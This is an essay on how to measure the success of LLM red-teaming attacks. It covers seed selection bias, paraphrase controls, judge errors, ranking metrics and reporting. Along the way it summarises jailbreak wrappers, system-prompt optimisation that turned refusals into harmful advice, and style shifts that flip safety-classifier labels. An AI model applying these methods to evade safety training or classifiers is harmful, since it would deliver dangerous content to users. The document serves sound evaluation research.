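Choosing the highest-scoring rewrite can also inflate the apparent rise. If an attacker writes 20 rewrites that all have a true score of 0.30, with the same random error as before, the highest reading will average about 0.49. Comparing that reading with a seed selected at 0.15 gives an apparent rise of 0.34, even though all the texts are equally unsafe. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt frequently changes when researchers repeat an evaluation.

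The remedy for regression to the mean is to select texts on one set of readings and measure the rise on another. Taking several readings before selection also helps, and *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends this for pain trials. Averaging ten independent readings cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.10 to about 0.03. Fewer than one in a thousand seeds with a true score of 0.30 would then pass a gate that requires a score below 0.20.

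### A control that the attacker didn't write

A tester can measure how much scores rise without an attack by adding a neutral paraphrase of each seed. The target answers the seed, the paraphrase and the attacker's rewrite the same number of times, and the classifier scores all the prompts and replies. If rₙ is the reply to the neutral paraphrase, the rise beyond the control is

[u(r′) − u(r)] − [u(rₙ) − u(r)] = u(r′) − u(rₙ)

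The score of the seed's reply cancels out, and so does the effect of choosing seeds whose replies happened to score low. The tester still needs the seed's reply to check whether the target was already giving harmful answers.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used a similar control on 19 guards, models that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. They translated the user's request but kept the action and its label identical. As a placebo, they changed only some of the spaces in the request. The placebo alone changed 12.7% of the verdicts from one guard, gpt-oss-120b. Another guard, TS-Guard, changed 9.3% of its verdicts when the request was in Turkish and 4.5% under the placebo, so nearly half of the apparent effect was noise. These rates count changes in both directions, but a test of rising scores should count only changes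 from safe to unsafe.

A paraphrase is more likely to move a reply's unsafe score across 0.5 when the original score is already close to 0.5. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) generated paraphrases of chatbot replies, used a language model to check that the meaning stayed the same, and scored them with six safety classifiers. Among replies that originally scored 0.25 or less, fewer than 1% had any paraphrase that crossed 0.5. Among those that originally scored between 0.25 and 0.75, 24% to 83% did, depending on the classifier.

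When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote replies in legal language, pirate talk and other unusual styles, the share of clearly safe replies whose label changed rose from 0.06% to 18.9% for one classifier, Granite Guardian 8B. A plain paraphrase is therefore too mild a control for an attacker that relies on unusual styles. The tester should also apply the attacker's style to requests known to be harmless.

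*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. The researchers wrote each of 100 harmful and 100 benign goals both plainly and inside a jailbreak wrapper, which surrounds the goal with other text. Wrapping the harmful goals raised the share of harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B from 5% to 27%. The researchers also scored each prompt's harmfulness from patterns inside the model. Wrapping lowered that score by about 0.22 on average for harmful goals, even though it made those prompts more effective, and raised it by about 0.03 for benign ones.

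The change in a prompt's score also did not predict which attacks worked. Among goals that Llama had refused in their plain form, ranking wrapped prompts by this change separated successes from failures with an accuracy of 0.42, where 0.5 is chance. This score comes from inside the model, so an ordinary safety classifier might behave differently. Still, the result is another reason not to treat a change in a prompt's score as evidence about the target.

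The control also needs as many attempts as the attack. An earlier comparison of 17 attacks gave most of them about 50 attempts per goal but sampled only one reply to each unaltered prompt, and reported a baseline of 31% for Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of the same prompts at a very high randomness setting, their judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best attack in the earlier comparison had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge, so much of its apparent advantage could have come from more attempts.

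A neutral paraphrase doesn't show whether the attacker's rewrite preserved the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) checks this by counting a rewrite as successful only if the reply is at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request. Like the intent score that Markasserithodi and colleagues use, this test should catch softened requests but not harm that the attacker added.

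### From scores to causes in one example

Suppose a tester has 200 seeds that passed a gate and measures them again with fresh replies. The target answers each seed and each new version five times, and the classifier's scores are averaged over those five replies. A flip means the average was below 0.5 for the seed and is at least 0.5 for the new version. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Average prompt score | Average reply score | Flips |
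|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.08 | 0.05 | – |
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.10 | 0.08 | 8 |
| Attacker's rewrite | 0.18 | 0.35 | 68 |

The average reply score rises by 0.30 with the attacker's rewrite and by 0.03 with the paraphrase, a difference of 0.27. The flip rate is 34% for the rewrite and 4% for the paraphrase, a difference of 30 percentage points. Random variation clearly isn't the main explanation for the rise with the rewrite.

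People then read the seeds, rewrites and replies for all 68 flips, without seeing the scores:

| What they find | Flips |
|---|---|
| The reply to the rewrite is harmless | 16 |
| The seed was already a harmful request | 12 |
| The seed was harmless and the rewrite added harm | 22 |
| Both prompts were harmless and the reply is harmful | 18 |

The target gave a harmful response to a harmless request for only 18 of the 200 seeds, or 9%. The readers also checked the eight flips under the paraphrase and found two more of this kind. Those two needed no attack, so the attack itself accounts for closer to 8%.

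The 12 flips from harmful seeds need a further check of how the target answered the seed. In nine, the target had refused the seed and then answered the rewrite, so it failed to recognise a harmful request in new wording. In the other three, it had already given a harmful answer to the seed and the classifier missed it, so the failure existed before the rewrite.

The readers should have expertise in the subjects they are judging. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. The sample also has to come from the model and attack under test, because a judge's error rate can change from one target to another.

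### A rise from 0.09 to 0.79

Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, report a large rise without a control of this kind. They searched for instructions that would make models answer harmful questions, using three general tools for improving prompts. The search changed only the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), which began as "Always answer to the question". GPT-5.1 scored each question and answer for danger from 0 to 1, and this score was both the search's objective and the measure of success.

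The search used 150 questions from two public collections. All four models reached their highest average score with the same tool, SIMBA:

| Model | Starting score | Score after search | Rise | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.792 | 0.702 | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.623 | 0.408 | 52% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.046 | 0.347 | 0.301 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.774 | 0.129 | 36% |

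The comparison is good evidence that Qwen's refusals depended heavily on its system prompt. Harsher questions can't explain the rise, because the questions didn't change. The same instructions had to work for many different questions, so they could hardly have contained all the harmful answers. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so an average over 150 independent questions has a standard error of at most about 0.04. The printed examples show refusals turning into detailed harmful advice.

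The exact size of the rise is less certain. The search could exploit GPT-5.1's errors, and the same model then measured the result. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 random examples and agreed with the scores, but even 25 correct scores out of 25 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 11% (one-sided 95% limit). The paper describes no separate test questions, so the instructions may work less well on new questions.

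Without a control, we also can't tell how much of the rise required optimisation. Testing a few ordinary rewordings of the starting instructions, as many times as the optimised ones, would have helped answer this. The starting instructions already push the models to answer, so the starting scores don't show how the models behave by default. The attack requires control of the system prompt, so it is relevant to developers and people running their own models, but usually not to someone typing into a finished chatbot.

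The paper says that the proprietary models had stronger safety at the start, but Gemini's starting unsafe score was the highest of the four. Gemini also had the smallest rise and the second-highest final score. A model that starts at 0.645 can rise by at most 0.355, whereas one that starts at 0.046 can rise by 0.954. Ranking the models by rise alone would make Gemini look the most robust, although its replies after the search were nearly as dangerous as Qwen's. Dividing each rise by the room available (last column) makes Claude look slightly more robust than Gemini.

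### Why different measures rank models differently

An average rise, a flip rate and an attack success rate can rank models in three different orders even if the classifier never makes a mistake. The next table shows results for three invented models, each tested on 100 pairs of replies. The threshold is 0.5, and the success rate counts every final reply that reaches it.

| Model | What happens to its scores | Average rise | Flip rate | Attack success rate |
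|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 100 go from 0.10 to 0.45 | 0.35 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30 go from 0.05 to 0.95, 70 stay at 0.05 | 0.27 | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20 go from 0.10 to 0.60, 50 stay at 0.90, 30 stay at 0.10 | 0.10 | 20% | 70% |

Model A looks worst by average rise, B by flip rate and C by attack success rate. The average rise includes increases that stay below the threshold. The flip rate does not count C's 50 replies that were unsafe from the start, while the attack success rate counts them as if the attack had caused them. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the attack success rate, and a researcher studying the effect of the rewrite needs the flip rate.

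The threshold matters even more when a single success is enough to count a goal as broken. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) gives the example of four attempts at a goal that all score 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the success rate is zero. If one attempt scores 0.51 and the other three score 0, the success rate is 100%, although the average score is far lower.

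The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3 under one attack. By human labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier reversed that order, with rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, and missed many replies to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs and weapons.

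Rankings are least reliable for models with similar scores. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different benchmarks and scoring methods. The six most stable models had rank standard deviations of at most 0.78, while the other seven, in the middle and lower-risk part of the ranking, had standard deviations of 1.30 to 2.57. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared six models using 12 wordings of the judge's instructions and also found most reversals in the middle of the ranking. A change of judge therefore usually doesn't reverse the order of two models whose scores are far apart, but the order needs checking when the scores are close.

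Judge errors can create a rise as well as a difference between models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

measured rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

Here a is the true rate of harmful replies, T is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and F is its false-alarm rate. If T and F are the same before and after a rewrite, subtraction gives

measured rise = (T − F) × true rise

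If the judge flags 90% of unsafe responses (T = 0.90) and 5% of safe ones (F = 0.05), the measured rise is 85% of the true one. But if the true rate stays at 10% and the attacker's odd style raises F from 0.05 to 0.15, the measured rate rises from 13.5% to 22.5% with no additional harm. A tester therefore has to estimate the judge's errors separately for seeds and rewrites, and for each model.

### How often users meet the failure

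A trained attacker searches for prompts that make the model respond unsafely, so its success rate measures how well the search works, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. If one of its prompts gets an unsafe response 80% of the time but only one user in a million would write anything like it, we would expect it to cause less than one failure per million prompts in ordinary use. A more ordinary prompt that gets an unsafe response 1% of the time may cause far more harm if thousands of people write it every day.

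In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two public lists of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, requests within the lists had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the lists may still resemble what deliberate attackers write. Kaur knows of no published collection of real attacks large enough to check this.

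A prompt that looks harmless isn't necessarily common. Xu and colleagues focus on requests that developers might plausibly send to a coding assistant, and count a request for fiction as unrealistic in that setting. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, separates deliberate attackers from benign users who trigger harmful content by accident, and notes that most safety research assumes a deliberate attacker. To estimate how often either group triggers harmful content, a tester would need a sample of that group's prompts or some evidence of how often the group writes prompts like the ones tested.

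Many successes from one attacker may also amount to little independent evidence. Kaur uses a standard correction for related attempts, which divides their number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of attempts in each related group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With eight rewrites for each of 100 seeds and a correlation of 0.5, the 800 attempts carry about as much information as 178 independent ones. If the attacker uses the same fictional frame for every seed, the real figure could be lower still. When an attacker adapts to earlier replies, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An independent repetition would have to start again with a new random seed and no shared history.

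A high success rate is also weak evidence about a particular model if the attacker succeeds against nearly every model. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of models with a serious safety problem and 10% of acceptable ones. A success is then nine times as likely if the target has the problem. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, a success is only 1.06 times as likely. Kaur therefore recommends running the same procedure on reference models whose condition is known.

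A single harmful reply still matters if people have checked it and the target gives it again on request. That proves the target can produce it, and for some kinds of harm, a developer may need to act on that alone.

### What a report should disclose

Published results often leave out the information needed to interpret a score. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harmfulness, only five developed their own definition, and only 13 used human annotation. Missing details also limit how others can use a result. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded each attack result with its target, judge, access assumptions and number of attempts. When those details were missing, they made only a narrower claim without numbers.

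For a reward based on a change in score, the following items would let a reader check most of the problems above:

| What to report | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| The two texts compared, the formula and the threshold | Whether the score concerns the prompts, the target or both |
| How the tester chose the seeds, and how many failed the gate | Regression to the mean |
| Average scores before and after, with the full spread | Room to rise, and movement that never crosses the threshold |
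| The same figures for a neutral paraphrase and a harmless request in the attacker's style | Noise and the classifier's reaction to style |
| Attempts per seed for every version, and whether one success was enough | Gains from trying more often |
| Versions and settings of the attacker, target and judge, including the judge's instructions | Whether another team can repeat the test |
| Human labels by cause, with the sampling method and the annotators' expertise | Where the harm came from |
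| Judge errors for each target and type of attack | Rises and rankings that the judge created |
| Results on new seeds, with fresh replies and a different judge | Overfitting and lucky selections |
| Who could send the prompts, and any evidence of how often they do | Relevance to real use |

Counts matter as much as percentages. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of flagged replies. A reader can calculate that 1.2% of the prompts caused a failure, but not how often a user who sent one of those four prompts would have seen a failure.

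A report of zero successes should also give the number of attempts. If none of 520 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57% at the 95% confidence level. If the 520 attempts are rewrites of a few dozen seeds, the limit should be higher, and readers can't calculate it unless the report gives the number of seeds.
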